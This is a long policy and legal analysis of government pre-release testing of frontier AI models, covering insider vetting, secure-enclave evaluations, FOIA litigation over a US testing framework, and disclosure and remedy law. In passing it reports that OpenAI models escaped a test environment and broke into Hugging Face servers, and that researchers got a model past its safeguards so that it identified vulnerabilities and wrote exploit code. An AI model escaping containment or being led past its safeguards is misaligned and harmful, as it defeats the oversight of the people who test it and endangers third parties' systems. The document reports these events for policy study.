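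Executive Order 13587 creates no rights that an outside party can enforce against the government, so a developer that wants to rely on these rules has to put them in its agreement. Agencies may also fail to implement the rules. The order had been in force for more than four years when Schulte copied the CIA's tools from a network that had no user monitoring.

The order also bars insider-threat programmes from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. A testing agreement could repeat that rule so that monitoring for theft isn't used to find employees who report wrongdoing through legal channels.

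### The British vetting levels

Britain has several levels of personnel checks. The table lists those most relevant to model testing, from the government's guidance *National security vetting*, updated in September 2024. "Some contractors" means those without a facility security clearance, which approves a company's premises for classified work.

| Level | Access it supports | Checks | Formal review |
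|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Official information; supervised access to SECRET assets in exceptional cases | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None specified |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Material of value to terrorists; certain sensitive sites | BPSS, a questionnaire, employer's records, full criminal record, Security Service (MI5) records | After 10 years, or 5 for some contractors |
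| Security Check (SC) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET assets; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | CTC checks plus credit and financial history | After 10 years, or 7 for some contractors |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET assets | SC checks plus a full review of finances and interviews with the person and referees | After 7 years |

Enhanced versions of SC and DV exist for a few posts. The department responsible for a post decides which level the post needs, and may review a clearance early if it sees a particular risk. Without an early review, someone with SC could go up to ten years between formal reviews, so the people who supervise them day to day have to catch any changes.

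At AISI, the vetting level varies by role, and some roles require no national security vetting. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but it tells applicants that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and DV at least ten. A developer that insisted on SC for every tester could therefore exclude a specialist who had just moved to Britain to join the institute. A more practical term would require SC only for people who can copy weights or read the most sensitive documents, and let others test the model through restricted accounts.

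### The gap for model weights

Neither country's public rules were written for model weights. Executive Order 13587 applies to classified networks, but a company's weights are commercial property and normally unclassified. If the NSA ran a model on a classified network, the network's monitoring would cover the people who used it, but the order wouldn't apply if CAISI tested the same model on an unclassified system. NIST suggests that the same standards can work outside classified systems, but the order doesn't require agencies to apply them there.

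The British levels mostly depend on the classification of the material, and a developer's confidential file has no British classification unless the government gives it one. But the guidance allows for stronger checks, because SC can also apply to people who don't work with SECRET assets but could cause "the same degree of damage". A department could reasonably decide that this includes anyone able to copy the weights of a model capable of dangerous hacking. The guidance doesn't mention AI, so the department would have to make that judgement itself.

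Vetting also places no technical limits on cleared staff, so an administrator can still copy a file. The public baselines don't specify how many people may access an AI model's weights, how fast data may leave the system or who must approve an export. NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI, and the project described in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* includes model weights and security controls for developers. As of October 2026, however, the project's page listed only a concept paper and a discussion draft about predictive AI. Agreements signed before the guidance is finished have to specify these controls themselves.

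The rules for government staff also do not cover the developer's employees, who usually have the fullest access to the weights. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues study security rules in seven sets of US regulations and industry schemes, including those for nuclear plants, chemicals and health care, and conclude that self-regulation by AI developers is likely to produce uneven security. One option they identify is to give developers more access to government programmes for vetting staff. This would help companies check the people who handle their weights, but it would also give the government more influence over whom they employ.

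### Where the test takes place

An agreement can also reduce insider risk by specifying which computers the tests run on, because people can't steal a file that never reaches them. The main options are the developer's servers, a government facility and a shared system that hides each side's material from the other.

When a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for unusual activity and close an account within minutes. This keeps the weights away from agency staff and contractors but not from the developer's own employees, who may also be able to see the evaluator's questions. Classified questions can't go on a commercial server that the government hasn't approved to hold them.

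Testing in a government facility reverses much of this. The evaluator keeps its questions on its own machines, and the government's vetting and monitoring rules apply if the network is classified. If the weights must be there too, the government's system administrators become insiders from the developer's point of view, and the developer can't see their logs or close their accounts. An agreement could let the developer's cleared staff install and delete the model. It could also require that the model stay encrypted when nobody is using it and that two people unlock it together.

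#### Privacy-preserving computation

The third option runs the test on the model inside a system that neither side can look into. One version uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Before sending anything to the enclave, each side can check a signed description of the software running inside it, a step called attestation.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial that OpenMined, a software non-profit, ran with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Each organisation put its confidential material on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test program. Both organisations then read and approved the program and the rules for who would see the results. The real material was encrypted and sent to a secure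 enclave, where the program ran. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down. A shared log recorded each action.

This procedure works as a two-person approval rule between organisations, since one dishonest tester can't change the program alone. It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so most of the time went on getting people to agree. That delay would be acceptable for a fixed set of questions, but an expert who chooses each question after reading the last answer couldn't wait half an hour every time. The parties could approve a long conversation in advance, but then the tester would see the answers and could leak them.

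The trial showed that the procedure could work, but did not test it at the scale of a commercial model. It used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's secret questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warn that when many chips work together, the timing of their communication might reveal information about the model. Reviewers still have to catch any program that hides pieces of the weights in its results, because the enclave runs whatever both sides approve.

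OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a test that used a much more realistic model. The enclave trial also ran on PySyft, OpenMined's software. "Double-blind" here means keeping each side's confidential material hidden from the other.

#### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

CAISI plans to study methods of this kind under its CRADA with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as possible reasons to keep material confidential during a test. The partners will use PySyft and its later versions, and CAISI expects the findings to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems.

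The announcement describes research and doesn't commit CAISI to using PySyft when it tests unreleased models. It names no participating developer, and its only specific example of something to measure is AI's effect on workers and productivity, whereas hacking and weapons tests need the tightest security. It also doesn't reproduce the contract or describe any vetting of the people who will work on the project. A developer that wanted CAISI to test its model this way would need to negotiate terms for it in its own agreement, including who reviews the test program and who may read the results.

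## Can freedom-of-information law open the agreements?

Anyone can request an unpublished evaluation agreement under a freedom-of-information law and challenge a refusal. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers records held by federal agencies. Its nine exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not require them to (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so an agency can release an exempt record unless another law forbids it.

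The main test so far is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, a lawsuit over the voluntary framework that the White House completed under Executive Order 14409. The case has shown that certain records exist but has not yet produced the text of any agreement.

### The Protect Democracy case

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sent much the same request to the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), it asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for access to models. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold for covered models.

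The group also asked the agencies to move its request ahead of others. ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. OSTP asked the group to deliver the request another way, and the other two agencies did not answer in time. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month, with a Vaughn index describing anything the agencies withheld.

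Protect Democracy gave the court several reasons to act quickly. Legal protections for companies that share information with GOLD EAGLE, the order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, were due to expire on 30 September. The group argued that Congress and the public should know how the clearinghouse worked before Congress decided whether to extend those protections. It also argued that developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a description of the review rules could be out of date by the time an ordinary lawsuit ended. It told the court that California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a statement in support, according to the group's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

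The group also pointed to how quickly others had disclosed a serious incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped their environment during an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks. However, OpenAI was describing its own test, whereas the framework may contain information from several companies and the government.

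In mid-September the government released the first records, the 132 pages that Marcus found almost entirely blacked out. The file's name indicates that they came from OSTP. On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request from six categories to four. It now wanted the framework's text, records given to companies on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

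ONCD answered on 30 October on behalf of all four defendants. It withheld every page of the 30 records it had found and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Protect Democracy posted the letter and index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail.

| Records | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
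|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter to AI developers, identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index contains no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The terms may not exist in writing, or an agency outside the lawsuit may hold them. The only record the government identified on legal authority is the draft order, which predates both programmes. If the search was complete, the four defendants have no later document that explains the legal basis for either programme.

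The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Such agreements usually settle what an agency will search for and when it will answer, but the agency can still claim exemptions. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none has been reported since. In a typical FOIA case, the agency would next defend its claims in sworn statements. It has the burden of proof, and the judge can read the records in private, which would be quick because there are only 60 pages.

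### Was the framework classified?

Exemption 1 protects information that an official has properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A risk to national security does not bring information under the exemption unless someone with the authority to classify it has done so.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government wrote in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording doesn't quite match any of the three classification levels. The standard is "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, "serious damage" for Secret, and "damage" for Confidential, so the quotation doesn't show which level the government is claiming.

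The claim is also hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark to Axios on 3 August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, and with the executive order, which classifies only the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy argued that the text appeared to be unclassified, citing both points and the government's disclosure of the framework to private companies.

One of several possible innocent explanations is that an official classified the framework after 3 August. Executive Order 13526, which sets the general rules for classification, allows this even after someone has requested a document under FOIA. The agency must then review each document separately, under the direction of its head, deputy head or a designated senior official. Late classification would be lawful if the agency followed these steps, but a judge might ask why releasing the text would be more dangerous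 now than when companies saw it.

Alternatively, only part of the framework may be classified. Officials mark each portion of a classified document with its own level, and the whole document takes the highest of those levels. One paragraph about the NSA's threshold could make a seven-page document Secret even if every other paragraph was unclassified. This would explain both the August remark and the claim under Exemption 1, but it would not justify withholding all seven pages unless other exemptions covered the unclassified paragraphs.

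The companies may also have seen a different version from the one in the index, or sent only staff with security clearances to the meetings. Or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Courts don't generally treat an anonymous remark to a reporter as an official disclosure, so the remark alone would not defeat the exemption.

The government's national security argument predates its answer to the lawsuit. In early August, the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that defenders of the secrecy had cited national security and the "evolving nature" of the document. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there could be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme worked.

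The best evidence would be the classification markings on the framework, with their date and the name of the person who classified it. A sworn statement could give these details without revealing the text.

The claim is more surprising for the emails about trusted partners. Government staff may not send classified information over ordinary email, so either the developers received the messages on an approved secure system or the messages were not classified when officials sent them. There may still be a security reason to keep the names secret, because a foreign intelligence service could use a list of everyone with early access to a powerful hacking model to choose whose accounts to steal. Executive Order 13526 also allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive that they do not reveal separately.

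### The cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires an agency to keep information secret or sets particular criteria for withholding it. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats by protecting the companies from lawsuits and exempting their reports from release under FOIA.

The act's protection from FOIA covers two kinds of information that others share with the government. A "cyber threat indicator" describes things like malicious software or a way to exploit a security flaw. A "defensive measure" is a technique or device for detecting, preventing or reducing a threat. A developer's report of a flaw found by its model could easily qualify, but a framework written by the government would not obviously qualify. A customer list doesn't fit well either, since it identifies buyers rather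 than threats. The government might argue that parts of the framework repeat defensive measures that developers had suggested, but this argument would at most protect those parts.

Protect Democracy's filings show that the act was in force when the government created the framework and the partner records. The act had lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, but Congress then extended it twice, most recently until 30 September 2026. In August the Senate passed a temporary spending bill that would have extended it until 11 December, while the House passed one with no extension. The filings predate 30 September, so they don't show whether the act was still in force when ONCD sent its letter on 30 October.

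A lapse would probably not have removed the protection, because the act's expiry clause keeps its rules in force for information obtained before the expiry date through activities the act authorised. All the records withheld under Exemption 3 date from before 30 September. The government's more serious difficulty is that the act may never have covered these records.

A lapse would matter more for GOLD EAGLE, because companies would lose the act's protections for new information they sent to the clearinghouse. A senior official said at its launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. The act therefore fits the clearinghouse's records better than the records in the index.

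### Drafts, legal advice and the president's communications

Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that a court would let the government withhold in a lawsuit. The government relied on three privileges under this exemption. The deliberative process privilege covers opinions and proposals that precede a decision. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege covers communications through which the president and close advisers make decisions, and it can cover final documents.

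The draft order of 24 May is a strong candidate for the first two. Trump had called off signing an earlier draft three days before, and officials were still discussing the text. The index describes an exchange about legal authorities between ONCD and government lawyers. Release could make officials less willing to question a president's plans in writing. The leak of the earlier draft weakens the case for secrecy only slightly, because the later draft may contain different advice.

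The framework itself is less likely to count as deliberative, because a policy that the government has adopted and started to use is no longer a proposal. The White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The 31 July text could still qualify if officials really did treat it as a draft for discussion with industry. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* that a draft can remain deliberative even if no later version ever appears, because the test is whether the agency treats the document as its final view.

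Sharing the text with companies may also weaken the case for withholding it under Exemption 5, which covers communications within or between agencies, with some room for outside consultants who advise the government. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to outsiders who dealt with an agency in their own interest. AI developers have an interest in the terms on which officials review their models. If officials gave them the same seven pages, Protect Democracy could argue that the document was no longer internal and that the government had given up any privilege.

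A presidential privilege claim would face a similar objection. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had distributed widely among agencies. The judge reasoned that the privilege protects the president's confidential decision-making and doesn't create a body of secret policy. The AI framework may have had fewer readers and, unlike the directive, is subject to an Exemption 1 claim, but companies outside the government have seen at least some of it.

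The government may also have to publish some policies even if no one requests them. According to the Congressional Research Service, FOIA directs agencies to publish their substantive and procedural rules. The government could argue that a voluntary arrangement isn't a rule. Protect Democracy calls the arrangement a "de facto regulatory regime", but that description alone doesn't establish a legal duty to publish.

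Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework and argued that ONCD and the agencies carrying it out "do not have executive privilege". That claim is too broad, because an agency can hold records of privileged communications with the president, but it is fair to ask the government to show that the privilege covers each record.

### Trusted partners and Argus Leader

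Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person, which can include a company. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act* says the exemption is meant to protect both the government and those who submit information. The government claimed it only for the trusted-partner records, not for the framework, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. The government is therefore apparently not withholding the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property as the companies' business secrets.

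The government says it derived the names of trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. Such names probably don't qualify as trade secrets under FOIA. FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that the federal appeals court in Washington limits trade secrets to information about how a company makes or processes its products, and specifically excludes customer lists. The names therefore have to qualify as confidential commercial information.

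The Supreme Court changed the test for confidential business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The lower courts ordered release under a test that federal courts had developed since 1974, which required the government to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The department accepted the result, but a grocery trade association appealed and won.

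The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show real harm.

Because of this ruling, the confidentiality terms of evaluation agreements matter to people who never signed them. If CAISI promises to keep a developer's safeguard designs secret, the promise helps CAISI refuse a later freedom-of-information request for those designs. An agency can also tell applicants that it won't keep their submissions secret, as NIST does with letters of interest in its consortium. An applicant would then find it hard to claim that it expected secrecy.

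A promise of confidentiality can't override FOIA, however, and it can't turn a decision made by officials into information obtained from a company. Suppose a developer submits a list of 100 customers and the government clears 20 of them. The developer supplied the list, but the government decided which customers to approve. The government could reply that publishing the 20 names would reveal part of the developer's list. That argument would be strong for customers whose names were still private, but weak for any that had announced their early access themselves.

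The single Commerce Department letter may date from late June, when the department restored access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 for selected trusted partners before lifting the export controls altogether. US export law has its own confidentiality rule for licensing information, which might protect such a letter better than the cybersecurity act does. In its account, Bot Mutiny doesn't mention the government citing that rule.

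### Harm and partial release

Since 2016, Congress has allowed agencies to withhold exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. This foreseeable-harm rule gives requesters a second argument for disclosure, but the strength of that argument depends on the exemption.

- For Exemption 1, it adds little. A federal judge in Washington reasoned in 2024 that properly classified information always meets the test, because officials may classify information only if its release could damage national security.
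- For Exemption 3, it adds nothing, because Congress left that exemption out of the rule.
- For Exemption 4, it brings back part of the test that *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the agency must show foreseeable harm to the commercial or financial interests of whoever supplied the information.
- For Exemption 5, a general warning that officials will speak less freely isn't enough. The appeals court in Washington expects an agency to explain how releasing the particular information would do harm.

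The rule could matter most for older trusted-partner emails. A customer's name might be valuable to a rival while a model is secret. Once the model is on public sale, the developer would need a better reason for withholding the name, such as the risk that a rival could use it to win over the customer.

Agencies must also release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asks any agency that claims it can't separate a document to state what proportion is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through the text. These details would help a judge assess the claim that none of the 60 pages contains a releasable passage.

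The claim is more plausible for a page of legal advice than for all 28 messages to developers. Officials could black out the partners' names and release the rest, unless the remaining text identified the customers or a secret model. That text would reveal more about the terms than the names would, and might show whether approval came with conditions, such as a ban on sharing the model or a duty to report leaks.

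Some of the framework's contents have also appeared in the press, such as its definition of a covered model, which Axios reported. Such leaks don't oblige the government to confirm the same passages, because it can generally keep information secret until an authorised official discloses that specific information. The government would find it hard to justify withholding sentences that merely repeat the published executive order, though a court might not order the release of a few isolated phrases with no informative value.

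### Requests for CAISI's agreements

The Protect Democracy case might leave CAISI's agreements unpublished even if it fully succeeds. The suit doesn't name NIST or the NSA, and the narrowed request covers the framework and GOLD EAGLE, not CAISI's contracts with individual developers. Anyone who wanted those contracts would have to request them from NIST.

A request for the standard terms alone would have the best chance. Even if the agreements are CRADAs, the CRADA statute protects developers' secrets and research results but doesn't automatically make the rest of the contract secret. A clause that lets CAISI share findings with other agencies, or gives the developer 30 days to review a report, reveals little about how a model works. But the developer might object that its negotiating position is also commercially valuable, and it can sue to prevent a release.

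### The British exemptions

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to AISI because the institute is part of a government department. Two of the act's exemptions are especially relevant to agreements with companies. The table compares them with the closest American and Australian rules.

| Rule | What it protects | Does a promise of secrecy matter? | Does the public interest count? |
|---|---|---|---|
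| US Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from outside the government | Yes, after *Argus Leader* | Not as a separate test, but the agency must foresee harm |
| UK section 41 | Information obtained from someone else, if release would be a breach of confidence they could sue over | Yes | Only in deciding whether a court would find a breach |
| UK section 43 | Trade secrets, and the commercial interests of a company or the government | Only as evidence of likely harm | Yes, the authority must weigh it |
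| Australian section 45 | Information whose release would let someone outside the national government sue for breach of confidence | Yes | Not as a separate test |
| Australian section 47 | Trade secrets, and information whose commercial value would fall if released | Only as evidence of value | No |

A British agreement's text is less likely to come under section 41 than the documents a developer hands over. In 2006 a tribunal ordered the disclosure of an agreement between Derry City Council and the airline Ryanair about the use of the city's airport. It held that the council had not "obtained" the terms from the airline, because the two parties had agreed them between themselves. By the same reasoning, AISI could keep Google DeepMind's technical documents confidential under section 41 but would probably need another exemption to withhold the contract's general terms.

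Under section 43, AISI would have to weigh the likely commercial harm against the public interest in knowing how the government handles powerful models. It could also cite national security. A separate, absolute exemption covers information supplied by or relating to Britain's intelligence agencies. Classified test methods would be hard to obtain, but a clause on who owns the results should be easier.

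No reply to a request for AISI's own testing agreements appears to have been published. The nearest known request went to a different department, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, in September 2025. It asked for all the department's current and former agreements with 14 named companies and organisations, including two Anthropic entities. In *FOI2025/08916* (2025), the department refused the request under section 12, which lets a department decline a request that would take too long to answer. The limit for central government is £600, or about three and a half working days.

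The refusal doesn't show whether the department had an agreement with Anthropic, and the department did not consider confidentiality. The department suggested asking about two or three organisations instead. A request to the technology department for AISI's agreements with one developer would be a much better test of the law.

### The Australian release

Australia has released more under freedom-of-information law about its dealings with a developer than either of the other governments. In September 2026 it published 43 pages about its negotiations with Anthropic. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Documents released under FOI* contains emails, part of a ministerial briefing and an unsigned copy of the memorandum of understanding. Many passages are blacked out, but the department printed the relevant section of the law beside each one, so readers can see why it was withheld.

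The most useful detail is the subject line of an email of 13 March 2026, "Updated MOU and Confidentiality Deed for further discussion". A deed is a formal legal document that can bind the person who signs it even if they receive nothing in return. The published memorandum has no confidentiality clause and isn't intended to have legal effect, so the parties were discussing a separate, potentially binding document on secrecy. This is direct evidence that a published memorandum may be only part of the arrangement.

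The release doesn't show whether anyone signed the deed or what it covered. It may have been unrelated to testing models. The same emails discuss the government's draft expectations for data centres, which officials had promised to send to Anthropic. The company may have wanted to protect its investment plans. The ministerial briefing describes the memorandum as a "head agreement" under which departments might later negotiate more detailed work, including on AI safety. A deed signed in March could have covered only the negotiations.

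The department withheld two three-page documents in full under section 45. The second comes right after the email about the deed and so could be the deed, though the page has no title. The department withheld another three-page document under section 47(1)(b), which covers information that would lose commercial value if released. It also blacked out a short passage in the briefing about Anthropic, partly on national security grounds.

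If the second document is the deed, the department treated the confidentiality agreement itself as confidential. Section 45 might cover a description of Anthropic's plans, but it less obviously covers ordinary clauses on how long a duty lasts or who may receive information. Someone could challenge the decision on those clauses alone, by asking the department to reconsider it or the Australian Information Commissioner to review it.

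## What happens if one side breaks the terms or walks away?

Neither side can enforce some evaluation agreements in court. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the British technology department and Google call their arrangement "voluntary, not legally binding". If Google DeepMind stopped giving AISI "priority technical access" after six of the 36 months, the government could not sue over the remaining 30. The memorandum has no termination clause, but either side can leave without one.

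English law may still protect information AISI has already received. A court can enforce a duty of confidence without a contract if someone receives plainly confidential information in circumstances that imply a duty to keep it secret. A developer could rely on this rule if its safeguard designs leaked, but it would have to prove points that a written clause would have settled.

Section 5(c) of US Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, rules out any new right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. A developer therefore couldn't sue just because officials failed to provide the "appropriate" protections the order calls for. The developer could still rely on a statute or a signed contract, because section 5(c) doesn't cancel rights from other sources.

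A CRADA is a contract, and in 2008 the US Court of Federal Claims held that the Air Force had breached one with Spectrum Sciences and Software by disclosing the company's confidential information about equipment for assembling munitions. If CAISI's agreements are CRADAs, developers are in a much stronger position than they would be under a memorandum.

Research contracts commonly let either side leave after giving notice, often 30 days in advance. The confidentiality terms need to outlast the rest of the contract. Otherwise, the evaluator could still have the developer's documents after the contract ends but no contractual duty to keep them secret.

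### A US developer's remedies

#### Punishing the official

The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work unless the law authorises the disclosure. A convicted employee loses the job and faces a fine and up to a year in prison. Only prosecutors can bring a case, and they rarely do. The act's wording leaves out most contractors' staff, so an agency that hires an outside testing firm needs to put equivalent duties in the firm's contract.

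#### Blocking a release

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler sued to stop a Defense Department agency from releasing information about its hiring of women and minorities. The company had to report that information because it held military contracts. The Supreme Court held that the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, gave Chrysler no right to sue. The exemptions in freedom-of-information law didn't either, because they permit an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. But a court could review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, and could block a release that the Trade Secrets Act forbade.

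The Court also held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure of trade secrets only if it rests on a power granted by Congress and the agency followed the proper procedure in making it. An unpublished voluntary framework would probably fail that test, in which case officials could not rely on it alone to publish a developer's trade secrets. It is less clear whether the act stops one agency from showing them to another for official purposes.

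This kind of lawsuit works only if the developer learns of the release in time. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before they release its confidential business information under freedom-of-information law. The order doesn't apply when an agency decides on its own to show a developer's documents to a trusted partner, so the developer needs a notice clause in its agreement. The Administrative Procedure Act also provides no damages, so it is of little use after a leak.

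#### Claiming damages

A developer seeking money can sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims. It must show that the official who made the promise had authority to bind the government, so a tester's assurance during a call wouldn't be enough.

Without a contract, a developer may still be able to sue the government for wrongful acts federal employees commit as part of their jobs. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed such a claim by Jerome Stevens, a drug company that accused the Food and Drug Administration of posting its manufacturing secrets on a public website. The claim would probably fail if an employee stole secrets to sell them, because the theft would be outside the employee's job. The developer could sue the thief, but few individuals could repay a loss like the $35 million that Peter Williams caused his employer.

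Detailed insider-risk terms can make it easier for a developer to prove that an agency broke the agreement. Suppose an agency promises that two people will approve every export of a model's weights, then lets one administrator copy them alone. The administrator committed the theft, but the agency breached the agreement by allowing the export without both approvals, and the developer can sue over that breach. It would be much harder to prove if the agency had promised only to take "appropriate" care.

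### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property protected by this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to register its pesticides, and it objected to a 1978 law that let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

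The Court asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it handed over each set of data. The answer depended on when Monsanto submitted the data, because Congress had changed the rules twice. The last column of the table shows the closest equivalent situation for an AI developer.

| Date of submission | Legal promise at the time | Claim for a taking? | Comparable AI developer |
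|---|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None | No | Sends documents before signing any agreement |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data marked as trade secrets, or use it for another applicant without consent | Yes | Has a written promise that limits both disclosure and use |
| From 1 October 1978 | The law openly allowed some disclosure and use | No, if the EPA kept to those rules | Accepts terms that allow agencies to share what they receive |

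Monsanto argued that the Trade Secrets Act had protected its earliest data. The Court disagreed, because a law that punishes government employees for unauthorised disclosure isn't a promise of confidentiality to the company. For the middle period, Congress had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, and Monsanto had relied on that guarantee when submitting its data. After 1978, the company knew the rules and chose to submit data in return for the right to sell its products.

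Suppose a developer lends CAISI a copy of a model's weights under a written promise that only the test team will use them. A senior official with authority to do so then gives the copy to a contractor that is building a model for the government. The developer would have a strong claim under *Monsanto*, because the government broke an explicit promise. If the developer had relied only on the executive order's phrase "appropriate confidentiality", its claim would be much weaker, because the phrase describes terms that officials still had to write and section 5(c) warns developers not to treat the order as a guarantee.

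A developer probably could not rely on *Monsanto* if a tester sold the same weights to a foreign broker without authorisation, because courts generally treat only authorised government acts as takings.

#### What money can't repair

Compensation can't make leaked information secret again. If a thief posts a model's weights online, the developer may win damages years later, but copies will still be in circulation. The court would also have to estimate the value of a product that might have become obsolete within months even without the leak. People harmed in a cyberattack that used the stolen model aren't parties to the agreement, so an award to the developer wouldn't compensate them.

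The government has a similar problem if a developer leaks the government's test questions or trains a model on them. The government could sue for breach if the developer had signed a binding promise, but the cost of writing new questions would be a poor measure of the loss. Payment would not make earlier scores reliable again or restore the secrecy of what the questions had revealed.

### The export controls of June 2026

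Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part in testing. But the government has other powers. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the company's early-access programme. Anthropic had not refused testing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

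The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The two sides disagree about how serious this was and what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that, according to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and the company refused. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work.

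Anthropic called the finding narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. These are the company's own tests, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. Neither of Anthropic's posts addresses Sacks' claim that the company refused a request to act.

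#### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

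Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the company inferred from other contacts that it was about the bypass.

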